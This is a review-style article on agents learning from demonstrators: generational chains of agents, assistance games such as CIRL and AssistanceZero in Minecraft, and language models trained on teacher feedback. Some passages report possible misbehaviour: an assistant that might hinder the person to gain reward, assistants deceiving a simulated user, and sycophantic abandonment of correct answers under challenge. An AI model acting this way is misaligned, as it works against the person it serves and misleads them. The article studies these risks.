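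The in-context agent is better suited to someone who wants to guide a finished agent, because it can use demonstrations in new worlds. The in-weights agent trained on a single sequence or set of cities and may have learned only that one solution. Like Borsa and colleagues' maze agent, it also finishes training without a demonstrator, so it may no longer respond to one.

### Three tasks

In Memory Sequence, the agent guesses the digits of a hidden string one at a time. It gains a point for each correct digit and loses one for a mistake.

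Goal Sequence adapts the grid game Goal Cycle. The agent walks around a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only the 3 × 3 area in front of it, and has to visit three types of goal in a hidden order. In Goal Cycle the order is a loop, and an agent that knows the loop has nothing more to learn. The order in Goal Sequence doesn't repeat, so a later generation can learn more of it than an earlier one.

The last task is a version of the traveling-salesperson problem, in which the agent must visit every city by as short a route as possible. Here the agent can't see where some or all of the cities are. It earns more for shorter steps, and if it revisits a city, it loses a point and the trial ends.

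| Task | In-context version | In-weights version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory Sequence | 3 possible digits, up to 24 in a row, 4 trials | 10 possible digits, up to 24 in a row, 100,000 training steps |
| Goal Sequence | 4 trials of 30 steps | Episodes of 50 steps |
| Traveling salesperson | 6 cities, 8 trials | 24 cities, 300,000 training steps |

### Chains against lone learners

A chain would be of little use if one agent could learn as much in the same time. Cook and colleagues therefore count accumulation as successful only if

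$$R_T(\text{generation } G) > R_{G \cdot T}(\text{lone learner}),$$

where R is the reward earned and the subscript is the length of a lifetime. The last of G generations, each with a lifetime of T, must beat a single agent whose lifetime is G times as long.

Averaged over ten runs, the chains passed this test in all three tasks. In Memory Sequence, the in-context agents also outscored the unreliable bots they had trained with. In the traveling-salesperson task, Cook and colleagues give an example in which the route through one set of cities shrank from 20.6 in the first generation to 17.4 in the fifth and 13.1 in the eighth, a total reduction of 36%.

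However, the lone learners did worse than they could have. In the in-context version of Memory Sequence, a mistake ends the trial. Finding each digit by elimination takes zero, one or two mistakes, and one on average, so an agent with perfect memory would get only about three digits into the string by its fourth trial. But the lone learner with the long lifetime had 32 trials, as many as eight generations with four trials each. Finding all 24 digits takes 24 mistakes on average, and this learner could make 32, so a perfect learner would usually have known the whole string. The chain could beat the lone learner only because the lone learner had failed to learn from much of its experience.

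In the traveling-salesperson task, a lone agent trained on the long episodes made no meaningful progress. But the chains had advantages. Their agents had trained beside an expert bot, and the budget counted only one agent per generation, although each had several and only the best became the demonstrator. The experiments show that several short lifetimes can be easier to train for than a long one, but not that a lone agent could never learn as much.

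In-weights accumulation also outperformed a single network trained for as long as five generations. This took one generation of accumulation in Memory Sequence and two in the traveling-salesperson task, where later generations added less. Cook and colleagues attribute the single network's weaker performance to primacy bias, the tendency of a network to fit its early experience too closely and then stop improving. Resetting the last two layers of a single network helped, and combining resets with a chain of generations helped more. Part of the chain's advantage may therefore come from starting again with new weights while the old network is still available to demonstrate what it learned.

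### Experts can be too good

The most important result for human guidance concerns the accuracy of the expert bot in training. Cook and colleagues trained agents for Memory Sequence with bots whose accuracy was 0.33, 0.67 or 0.86, then compared how well chains of these agents did without the bot. An accuracy of 0.33 is no better than guessing, since there are three digits to choose from.

Agents trained with a bot that acted too randomly did not learn to use other agents' behavior, because the bot's behavior gave them little useful information. But the chains also did worse when the bot had been too accurate. The researchers attribute this to agents relying on the bot and not learning to explore enough for themselves. They needed to explore at test time, when the first demonstrator knew nothing and they had to improve on each one that followed.

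This is the opposite of the usual result in imitation learning, where better demonstrations produce better agents. In Goal Sequence, the best bots were more accurate, though still imperfect. The researchers suggest that learning from others is harder there because the agent has to find and follow the demonstrator. This effort would be less worthwhile if the bot were often wrong.

Agents trained with an imperfect expert gain some of the independence that the DeepMind agent lacked when it followed a bot into the wrong spheres. With that independence, they could also depart from a person's demonstration.

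### What reaches the next generation

In Goal Sequence, each generation's score typically dipped a little in the last trial or two, when the agent rarely or never saw its demonstrator. The agents could recall most of the sequence but still depended somewhat on the demonstrator.

The dip matters because the next generation sees only the last trial. Anything an agent can do only while it sees its demonstrator is missing from its own demonstration. Choosing the best agent in each generation makes up for some of this loss, and the chains still improved.

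In Goal Sequence, Cook and colleagues chose whom the agents could copy. They explain in an appendix on selective social learning that agents in Memory Sequence saw the whole previous generation and had to learn whom to copy. In the in-context version, though, the demonstrators appeared in order of performance, so an agent could do well by copying the first one without judging any of them. In the in-weights version the order was no help, but the networks trained beside the same few predecessors throughout, so they could learn from their own rewards which one to trust.

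The appendix gives no measure of how selective the agents became. A simple check would be to shuffle the demonstrators at test time. An agent that relied on their order would then start copying the wrong ones.

### Starting a chain with a person

To start an in-context chain with a human demonstration, the researchers would only have to substitute a person for the demonstrator whose memory is blank. In Goal Sequence, agents see one another as marks on a grid, and a mark that a person controlled would look the same. The first generation might then learn in four trials what would otherwise take several generations to learn.

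It is harder to tell how much of the demonstration would be left after that. Scores measure how well each generation does, not where its behavior came from, and a chain of agents could improve steadily while replacing everything the first demonstrator did.

Suppose a staff member shows the first office robot which bin takes batteries, and also knocks before entering meeting rooms. Following the bin rule earns reward, so later robots will tend to keep it, and could rediscover it if they lost it. Knocking takes time and earns no reward, so a robot that skips it will empty more bins and is therefore more likely to become the next demonstrator. After a few generations, the robots might sort rubbish perfectly but no longer knock before entering meeting rooms.

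Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, measured how well a strategy survives when it passes in the opposite direction, from machines to people. Participants earned points by choosing routes through networks in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. In 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 participants discovered this strategy. In another 15 populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned it. Each later generation had eight people, who saw the average scores of five earlier players and chose one to learn from.

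The strategy lasted through all four later generations in 9 of these 15 populations. In the other 6, some people learned it, but it then died out. By the last generation, everyone's chain of teachers led back to a machine. The 75 people who had started alongside the machines had no such lasting influence.

The strategy spread because people could see that it scored better. In a simulation of the experiment, the machines' advantage disappeared when learners chose their teachers at random. A person who demonstrated something useful to a chain of agents might have the same success, but someone who demonstrated a courtesy that lowered the agents' scores would be more like the 75 people whose lines died out.

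Researchers could test the human demonstrator's influence separately from the reward by using a task with two equally good solutions, as in DeepMind's test of direction. The demonstrator would show one solution, and the researchers would count how many generations of agents kept using it.

### Losses along the way

A demonstration can also be lost because agents copy it badly. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) models a chain in which each learner makes one observation of an unknown set of probabilities and sends its belief to the next through a channel of limited capacity. When the channel carried less than about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first. A garbled message reached them as a confident belief, and one observation was not enough to correct it. With 7.5 to 10 bits, the chains often improved and then leveled off.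 Above 10 bits, they did almost as well as with perfect communication. Learning from the most successful members of the previous generation partly made up for a poor channel.

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing a chain of learners that starts with a person. Its artificial learner plays simple video games, infers the rules and can read written advice. Advice from human players cut the number of attempts it typically needed from 2.5 to 1.25. But after a false warning about some harmless green blocks, the learner avoided them for its first three episodes.

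In a separate experiment, ten of these learners played in turn, with two lives each, and each left advice for the next. Scores rose in the games that the first learner had not already mastered, with occasional setbacks in two of them. One of those two games had two good strategies, but a message could describe only one, which steered later players away from the other. An early choice can therefore influence a chain for some time. No human advice started these chains, so the study tested advice from person to machine and from machine to machine only separately.

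Language models have a mixed record with material that others pass to them. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that in chains of storytellers, AI drops core elements in pursuit of novelty, while people keep the characters and the thread of the story. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) had four small language models solve mathematics and science problems, keep only the solutions that all the other models accepted, and train on those. Their average accuracy rose from 41.5% to 54.8%, but it fell to 37.8% when they trained without the check by other models. In such a group, a person's contribution would last only if the models approved it. The models could check a proof this way, but not a preference, because a preference has no correct answer.

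*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements of loss. Six language models explored 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

Here the lone agent did better than the chain. For most of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did only as well as the lone agent had done after about four lives. This doesn't contradict Cook and colleagues, whose lone learners made poor use of a long lifetime, whereas these language models could draw on their whole history. The layout also changed with every life, so the notes had to give the next agent general rules rather than a route. And each generation had only one agent, so there was no best one to choose.

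Liu graded the notes fact by fact. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 89% of the rules that were correct in one note were still correct in the next. Of the rules missing from one note, 14% appeared in the next, because agents could sometimes work them out from their own experience. The share of correct rules leveled off at about half.

A person's preference would have only the first of these numbers on its side. If an agent can't rediscover the preference by exploring, then nothing replaces it once it drops out. Supposing that agents copy preferences as reliably as rules, which Liu did not test, the chance that one survives seven handovers is

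$$0.89^7 \approx 0.44,$$

and after twenty it is about 0.10.

Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writers could read the full record of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, in the ten worlds where each model had lost the most. Asking for more careful notes hardly helped. By analogy, people could preserve a demonstration by keeping the original recording and showing it to every generation, instead of relying on copies of copies. This would avoid copying errors, but agents could still learn to ignore the demonstration.

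## Assistants that must watch a person to learn the goal

The DeepMind team had to keep making its tasks harder so that its agent would still need the bot. Another design avoids this problem by making the reward depend on what a person wants, which only that person knows. An office robot can discover the sorting rule from its own rewards, but it needs a colleague's help to learn how she would like her desk arranged.

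### The assistance game

Researchers call this arrangement an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a human H and a robot R. At the start, chance draws a parameter θ, which fixes the goal. The human observes θ and the robot doesn't, although both know how likely each value is. They then act step by step and receive the same reward, so the best pair of policies maximizes

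$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The robot's policy can use everything that has happened so far, including the human's actions, except past rewards. It can't use θ, and past rewards would soon reveal it. Apart from what the starting situation suggests, the robot can learn about the goal only from what the human does.

Inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from behavior, but the robot may end up adopting that reward as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot whose owner makes coffee every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to get the human what they want.

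### Paperclips or staples

In one of their examples, the two players make office supplies. The value of p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

A robot that hasn't watched the human can only use the average value of θ, which is ½. Ninety of either item would then be worth 45 on average, and 50 of each would be worth 50, so it makes 50 of each. Now suppose the robot sees the human make two staples, and knows that the human does this when θ is below ⅓. The average value of θ falls to ⅙, and 90 staples are worth

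$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{6}\right)\times 90 = 75,$$

while 50 of each are still worth 50. The human's one move has changed the robot's best action. If the human also makes two paperclips when θ is above ⅔ and one of each in between, watching raises the value of the robot's output from 50 to about 66.7 on average.

Sharing the reward also gives the human a reason to teach. With θ = 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that took this as a preference for staples would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 but can gain 4.1 from the robot's production. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that developers should expect experienced users to demonstrate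 in whatever way teaches fastest, even if it isn't the best way to do the task.

### An assistant that learned to ask

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained an assistant this way in small grid worlds. The assistant shared a 5 × 5 grid and ten objects with a second network, the "principal", which stood in for a person. Only the principal knew which of two kinds of object to collect. Both networks received +1 for each object of the right kind and −1 for each of the wrong kind, whoever picked it up, but the assistant didn't see these rewards during the ten-step episode. The two networks learned together, and neither was rewarded for communicating.

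On new layouts, the pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 for a pair in which both agents knew the target. With a penalty of 0.4 points for each move the principal made, the assistant took over most of the work and earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points, while a lone principal earned only 1.2. The assistant could sometimes tell what to collect from the principal staying still.

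The assistant also actively sought information. When the assistant and the principal could each see only adjacent squares, the assistant walked with the principal until one of the principal's moves revealed the target, then collected objects alone. In another experiment, the assistant already knew the target in half the episodes, so the principal had less reason to reveal it unprompted. When the assistant didn't know the target, it moved into the principal's view, which served as a question. The principal then moved one step closer if the object was worth collecting and stayed still otherwise.

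Ten people who didn't know the research then took the principal's place. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the assistant and its usual partner had scored 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected the wrong kind of object throughout. In the remaining games, they scored 4.7 together, so the assistant cooperated well with people when it had inferred the right goal.

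Woodward and colleagues attribute the misunderstandings to habits that the two networks had formed together. For example, in the experiment with the narrow view, a pair usually made its first move in the same direction, but that direction differed from one training run to the next. They suggest training each assistant with many principals. They also note that an assistant can learn only from the kinds of behavior that emerged in training, so it might not learn from a person who points at things in a new way.

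### Building a house without seeing the plan

Woodward's assistant had to choose between two goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) examines whether assistance games can work with goals as varied as people's. In its version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

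If d(s, θ) is the smallest number of blocks that the players must still place or break to finish the house, the shared reward for a step from s to s′ is

$$R = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta),$$

or +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to help dig a foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations.

The researchers first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, alongside a simulated builder that imitated people, and it learned to do almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and the shared reward also rose and fell with the builder's actions, so the easiest thing to learn was to leave the blocks alone. DeepMind's solo agents had learned to avoid the spheres in much the same way. An agent may therefore fail to learn from a person even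 when that person is its only source of information.

The assistant trained with the best version of PPO built 7% of the house. This version added a training signal for placing correct blocks and rewarded the assistant only for its own work. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's work could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

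Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. Such a search needs to know what each move will lead to and what it will earn. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them. From the history of the episode, its network produces four outputs:

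- the assistant's likely best actions
- an estimate of future reward
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house
- the person's likely next action

During the search, the program picks an action for the assistant, samples one for the person from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the plans it considers possible:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_\theta \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')\, R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta),$$

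where h′ is the history including those two actions. If the network gives a block a probability p of being right, placing it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 immediately. The assistant therefore has reason to build where it is more than 50% sure and to wait for more evidence elsewhere. In training, the program compares the network's predictions with the true plan and with what the simulated builder really did.

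With the same simulated builder as before, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder placed or broke from 200 to 158. After training, it did equally well without the search, so the network itself had learned how to help. A version without memory did not help build the house at all.

### Tests against other assistants and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants by methods similar to those behind language-model products. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated episodes with the plan removed, and acted when it was confident, somewhat like an autocomplete program for code. The researchers then fine-tuned this network to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build. They tested all three assistants with a more realistic simulated builder, on houses that were not in the training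 set:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Action prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Action prediction and fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

This comparison disadvantages the fine-tuned assistant, which had only nine recorded sessions of human help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practice in simulation and check its guesses against the plans. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step for language models, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge.

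Sixteen people then each built a house five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human.

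Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one session, it had built the walls one block too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant took this as evidence about the whole wall and helped break the rest. The DeepMind agent, by contrast, kept following a bad route even while it was losing points.

### Why the assistant has to watch, and when it can stop

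In an assistance game, the assistant can't find out the goal by itself, because every episode has a new goal and the assistant can't see its rewards. By contrast, a learner could also discover by itself what DeepMind's bot and the experts of Ye and colleagues showed it. However capable an assistant becomes, it can't deduce the design of a house that exists only in someone else's plan. Further training should therefore not make it stop watching the person, as long as the goals keep varying. It may still watch for less time, because a better assistant can guess the rest of a house from fewer blocks.

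Within a single task, the incentive ends once the assistant is sure enough of the goal. The value of an observation o is the improvement it makes possible in the assistant's choice of action,

$$\text{value of watching} = \mathbb{E}_o\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)\mid o]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a;\theta)],$$

which is zero if nothing the person might do would change that choice. The robot in the office-supplies example prefers 90 staples to 50 of each whenever its average estimate of θ is below 4/9. If it starts out certain that θ is less than 0.4, it can make staples without looking at the human, even though it doesn't know θ exactly. If it is wrong and the human makes two paperclips, it will still make staples, because it has ruled out every value of θ that would favor anything else.

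*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to decide when a language model should ask a question. The system lists what the user might mean, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the system often calculated that asking first had no benefit.

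The basic game also assumes that the goal stays the same. If someone decides halfway through that the house should have a flat roof, an assistant trained only with people whose plans stay fixed might mistake the change for an error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the preference can change from one round to the next.

### When the assistant misreads people

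An assistant can infer a goal from behavior only if it has some model of how people with different goals behave. If that model is wrong, the assistant can infer the wrong goal even when it watches carefully.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which nothing the person does can prevent this. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. The person wants a shape that needs both new blocks at the side, but the robot thinks the goal is more likely an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot also assumes that the person chooses blocks as if working alone.

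Let b be the probability that the robot initially gives the correct shape. Someone who wanted that shape would have to place a block at the side, while someone who wanted the L would do so half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the robot therefore believes in the correct shape with probability

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If b is 0.2, this is only ⅓, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the L. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also makes an L.

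The proposed solution is for the robot to assume that people consider how it will react. Someone who wanted the L could have made this clear by placing a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. The robot then builds the right shape regardless of what it believed at first. Critics have objected that this only works if people reason that way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do even if people don't reason that way, but they tested the idea only on modeled people. The problem is less severe in Minecraft, because a person can give the robot more evidence by breaking a wrong block.

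How accurate the assistant's model of the person has to be depends on the kind of error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that small errors in the model, if chosen maliciously, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions the paper considers reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot's false assumption that people were roughly rational did much more harm than their irrationality itself. For example, if a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, a robot that assumes they are rational will conclude that they didn't want the larger one.

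Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight simulated builders to test how much this matters in practice. Two of the builders were reinforcement-learning agents that built as well as they could. They finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and the assistants trained with them were the worst. Three builders imitated recordings of five people but worked too slowly, finishing 13–18%. The last three combined imitation with planning and finished 40–44%, and the assistants trained with them were the best. The assistant in the human study had trained with one of these three, so a model based on only 18 recorded sessions was good enough to train an assistant that could help new people.

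But those people could see the plan as a transparent blueprint in the game, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) that the usual methods of inferring preferences can fail when people are still finding out what they like. Someone designing a real house might put up a wall just to see how it looks, and an assistant that expected a fixed plan could take it as a sign that the person wants more walls.

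Laidlaw and colleagues propose using assistance games to train language models as well. A second model would play a person with a task that the assistant has to discover through conversation, and a third would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the person, because fooling the simulated person would not fool the judge. But the simulated person determines what happens after each of the assistant's replies, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) identifies this as a source of the gap between training and real use. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) therefore tests its assistants with real users after training them on simulated requests with parts left out. It measures both the quality of the result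 and how much effort the questions require from people.

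## Language models trained to learn from a teacher

A demonstrator that uses language can explain a mistake as well as show how to avoid it. In February 2026, two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind published methods for training language models to learn from such a teacher. A student model tries to solve a problem, a teacher model with information the student lacks comments on the attempt, and the student tries again. The student earns reward only for reaching the correct answer.

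*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini et al., 2026) takes the term "social meta-learning" from research on how children learn to learn from others. Its lead author, Jonathan Cook, previously led the study of generations of agents. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook et al., 2026) applies nearly the same method to a larger model.

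### A dialogue about a wave

Klissarov and colleagues print several dialogues between a teacher and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model they had trained in this way. One is about the equation

$$\partial_t u + u^2\,\partial_x u = \partial_{xx} u - (x-t)^{-2},$$

which describes a quantity u that varies with position x and time t. The student has to work out how u behaves when x − t becomes very large.

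The student first answers −1/(x − t), which shrinks to zero. A program marks this wrong. The teacher, which has the reference solution and instructions not to reveal it, replies that the student was wrong to assume u must tend to zero. The student then proposes a constant, (√5 − 1)/2. The teacher says the student has also assumed too simple a form for how u approaches its limit. On its third attempt, the student looks for solutions close to 1 and finds the reference answer, 1 + 1/√(x − t).

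The same model without this training also started with −1/(x − t). It received similar hints but gave the same answer twice more, the last time without any visible reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues call this a lack of "in-context plasticity", meaning that new information in the conversation doesn't change what the model does. *Feedback Friction* (2025) had found that other models also failed to use corrections, even after several chances.

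The untrained model's answer may have been defensible, though. Substituting −1/(x − t) into the equation as printed makes the largest terms on the two sides match, so it is also an approximate solution. The paper shortens the problem, and the missing part may contain a condition that rules this answer out. If it doesn't, the student succeeded by replacing a defensible answer with its teacher's.

### How the reward works

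A dialogue ends when the student gives the correct answer or runs out of turns. Cook and colleagues discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 per turn, so from the start of the dialogue, success on attempt k is worth

$$r = 0.7^{\,k-1}.$$

The student above succeeded on its third attempt, which would be worth 0.49. A correct first answer is worth 1, and a dialogue that never reaches the correct answer is worth 0.

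The training algorithm runs eight dialogues about the same problem and compares them. Each dialogue's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes the student's replies more likely in dialogues with a positive advantage and less likely in the others. Suppose two dialogues succeed on the second attempt, one succeeds on the fourth and five fail. The mean reward is about 0.22, and the advantages are about 1.6 for the quick successes, 0.4 for the slow one and −0.7 for the failures.

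If all eight dialogues fail, they get the same reward and the student learns nothing from them. A teacher makes this less likely because its hints can help the student solve problems it can't solve alone. The teacher doesn't need to be better at math than the student. Cook and colleagues found that a stronger teacher helped when they tested a student, but in training, a copy of the student that knew the answer was nearly as good.

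The discount also rewards the student for needing less help, since a correct first answer receives more reward than one that follows a hint. The student can find the answer without help, unlike the assistant in an assistance game, so once it is good enough at mathematics it will solve the problem before the teacher says anything.

### From mathematics to code and to partial questions

Cook and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open Google model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 500 others. They allowed up to four turns per problem in training and ten in testing. For comparison, they trained the same model by reinforcement learning to solve each problem in one turn. They gave one version of this single-turn model four times as many attempts per problem to make up for the shorter training episodes.

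The two kinds of training produced about the same accuracy on the first attempt. The student trained in dialogue then gained a larger advantage in accuracy with each turn, and it continued to benefit from comments well beyond the fourth. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer after every comment. This probability rose during the conversation for a model trained on successful dialogues but showed no clear trend for the original model.

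The skill carried over to programming, where the teacher had the results of tests run on the student's code. A student trained only on mathematics improved more over the conversation than one trained in single turns. Training on code also helped with mathematics.

Cook and colleagues then tested a different kind of conversation. In the benchmark *Lost in Conversation*, a simulated user reveals a problem piece by piece, as people often do. These are the percentages of mathematics problems that the models solved:

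| Training on mathematics problems | Whole problem at once | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Imitating solutions, single turn | 92.5 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, single turn | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Imitating successful dialogues | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| Reinforcement learning in dialogue | 94.1 | 69.9 |

Single-turn training made the model slightly better at complete problems but hardly helped when information arrived in pieces. Training in dialogue raised its score in that setting by about seven points, even though every training problem had been complete from the start. The model still scored 24 points lower than when it saw the whole question at once.

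### Learning to ask

A student that lacks information could ask for it, but reinforcement learning alone was slow to discover this. The reward helps to explain why. A student that guesses wrongly gets a comment anyway, so a guess has a chance of being right and also does some of the work of a question. Let g be the chance that a guess is right, h the chance of success on the next turn after a comment on a wrong guess, and h′ the chance after an answer to a question. Looking only two turns ahead, asking pays if

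$$0.7\,h' > g + 0.7\,(1-g)\,h.$$

For example, if g is 0.2 and h is 0.4, h′ must be above about 0.61. A question must therefore yield much better information than a wrong guess would.

Cook and colleagues addressed this with a preliminary stage called Q-priming, in which the student imitates dialogues that contain good questions. They created these questions by showing the student model the teacher's privileged information and having it write a question that would have been useful. At turn t, they replaced a wrong answer with one of these questions with probability 0.75^t, so most of the questions came early.

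After the reinforcement learning that followed, the final model still asked questions, and it solved more problems than a model whose first stage had no added questions. When given a problem piece by piece, it was over five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification, and it made far fewer premature attempts at an answer.

Other researchers have directly trained models to ask questions. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) removes a necessary premise from some problems and trains a model to choose between solving the problem and asking for what is missing. Like Q-priming, *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses imitation followed by reinforcement learning, here for software tasks with missing details. After the imitation stage, its model often asked for information already in the task description, or used stock questions that ignored the details of the task. The reinforcement learning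 stage then rewarded better questions.

It is hard to reward both the decision to ask and the quality of the question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a reward for the information gained from a question produced useful questions but too few of them. A bonus for asking about ambiguous requests had the opposite effect, and the model needed both rewards. The simulated user always cooperated and answered accurately, which real people may not do. Making simulated users less helpful does not easily solve this problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tried several training schedules with simulated users who left information out, but none of the resulting models served such users better than a model trained with ideal users.

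### A larger model, and a student that becomes its own teacher

Klissarov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma and then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After training on private mathematics problems, Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult set of problems when both had a teacher. Single-turn training improved Flash only slightly.

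With a teacher present, the trained model also improved on three unfamiliar kinds of task. Its score rose from 20.5% to 23.6% on puzzles with colored grids, from 33.3% to 37.0% on competitive programming, and from 42% to 56% on puzzles about unfamiliar languages, which account for two thirds of the total gain. A model trained in single turns did no better on average than the original.

Cook and colleagues concentrate on incomplete questions and on learning to ask, while Klissarov and colleagues focus more on whether the skill is useful without a teacher. They tested the trained model on ten other multi-turn tasks, such as poker, solving a maze and working out what a user likes. Its average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7, with the largest gains in grouping words by a hidden connection and in the maze. It got slightly worse at editing code and at a word-chain game.

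They also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the answer the teacher had, so it had to work out from a failed attempt what was wrong. It could then criticize and revise its own attempts, and it did better this way than a student with a teacher who had the answer. The student resembles the DeepMind agent in GoalCycle3D that learned to find the order of the spheres for itself. This ability is useful, but a model that has it may depend less on what people tell it.

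### How much the teacher contributes

A student that gets ten attempts will solve more problems than one that gets a single attempt, even without a teacher's comments. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in thirteen open models that had no special training in using feedback. On the same collection of competition problems that Cook and colleagues used, nine further attempts without comments raised accuracy by 20.7 percentage points on average, compared with 36.9 points with the best available teacher. Retrying therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement on these problems, and for 43% to 51% of it in the other three kinds of task.

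The February studies partly avoid this problem because they compare students that had the same teacher and the same number of attempts. However, a trained student might also be better at retrying in general. Trained students also improved on tasks without a teacher, which suggests that better retrying explains part of their improvement.

Cupiał and colleagues also had every model teach every other model. The choice of student explained 77–97% of the variation in improvement, while the choice of teacher explained 1–12%. This supports the decision to train the student, and it is encouraging for people who aren't expert teachers. But even a person who explains things well may have little effect on a model that learns poorly from explanations.

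### Comments that always follow a mistake

Neither February study used human teachers or tested wrong or conflicting advice. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, but leave the question to later work.

The design is somewhat concerning because the teacher only comments on wrong answers. A dialogue ends as soon as the student is right, so the student can safely take any comment as proof that its last answer was wrong, just as the DeepMind agent could safely follow a bot that never made a mistake.

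A formula from Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, makes the problem clearer. Suppose someone challenges a set of answers of which a share a is right. The model corrects a share c of the wrong ones and abandons a share k of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k.$$

In the February training, only wrong answers get a comment. The reward therefore depends only on the share of those answers the student corrects, so the student never has to learn to defend a right answer. Outside training, people also challenge right answers. If two thirds of the challenged answers were right and the student corrected 40% of the wrong ones, its overall accuracy would fall if it abandoned more than 20% of the right ones.

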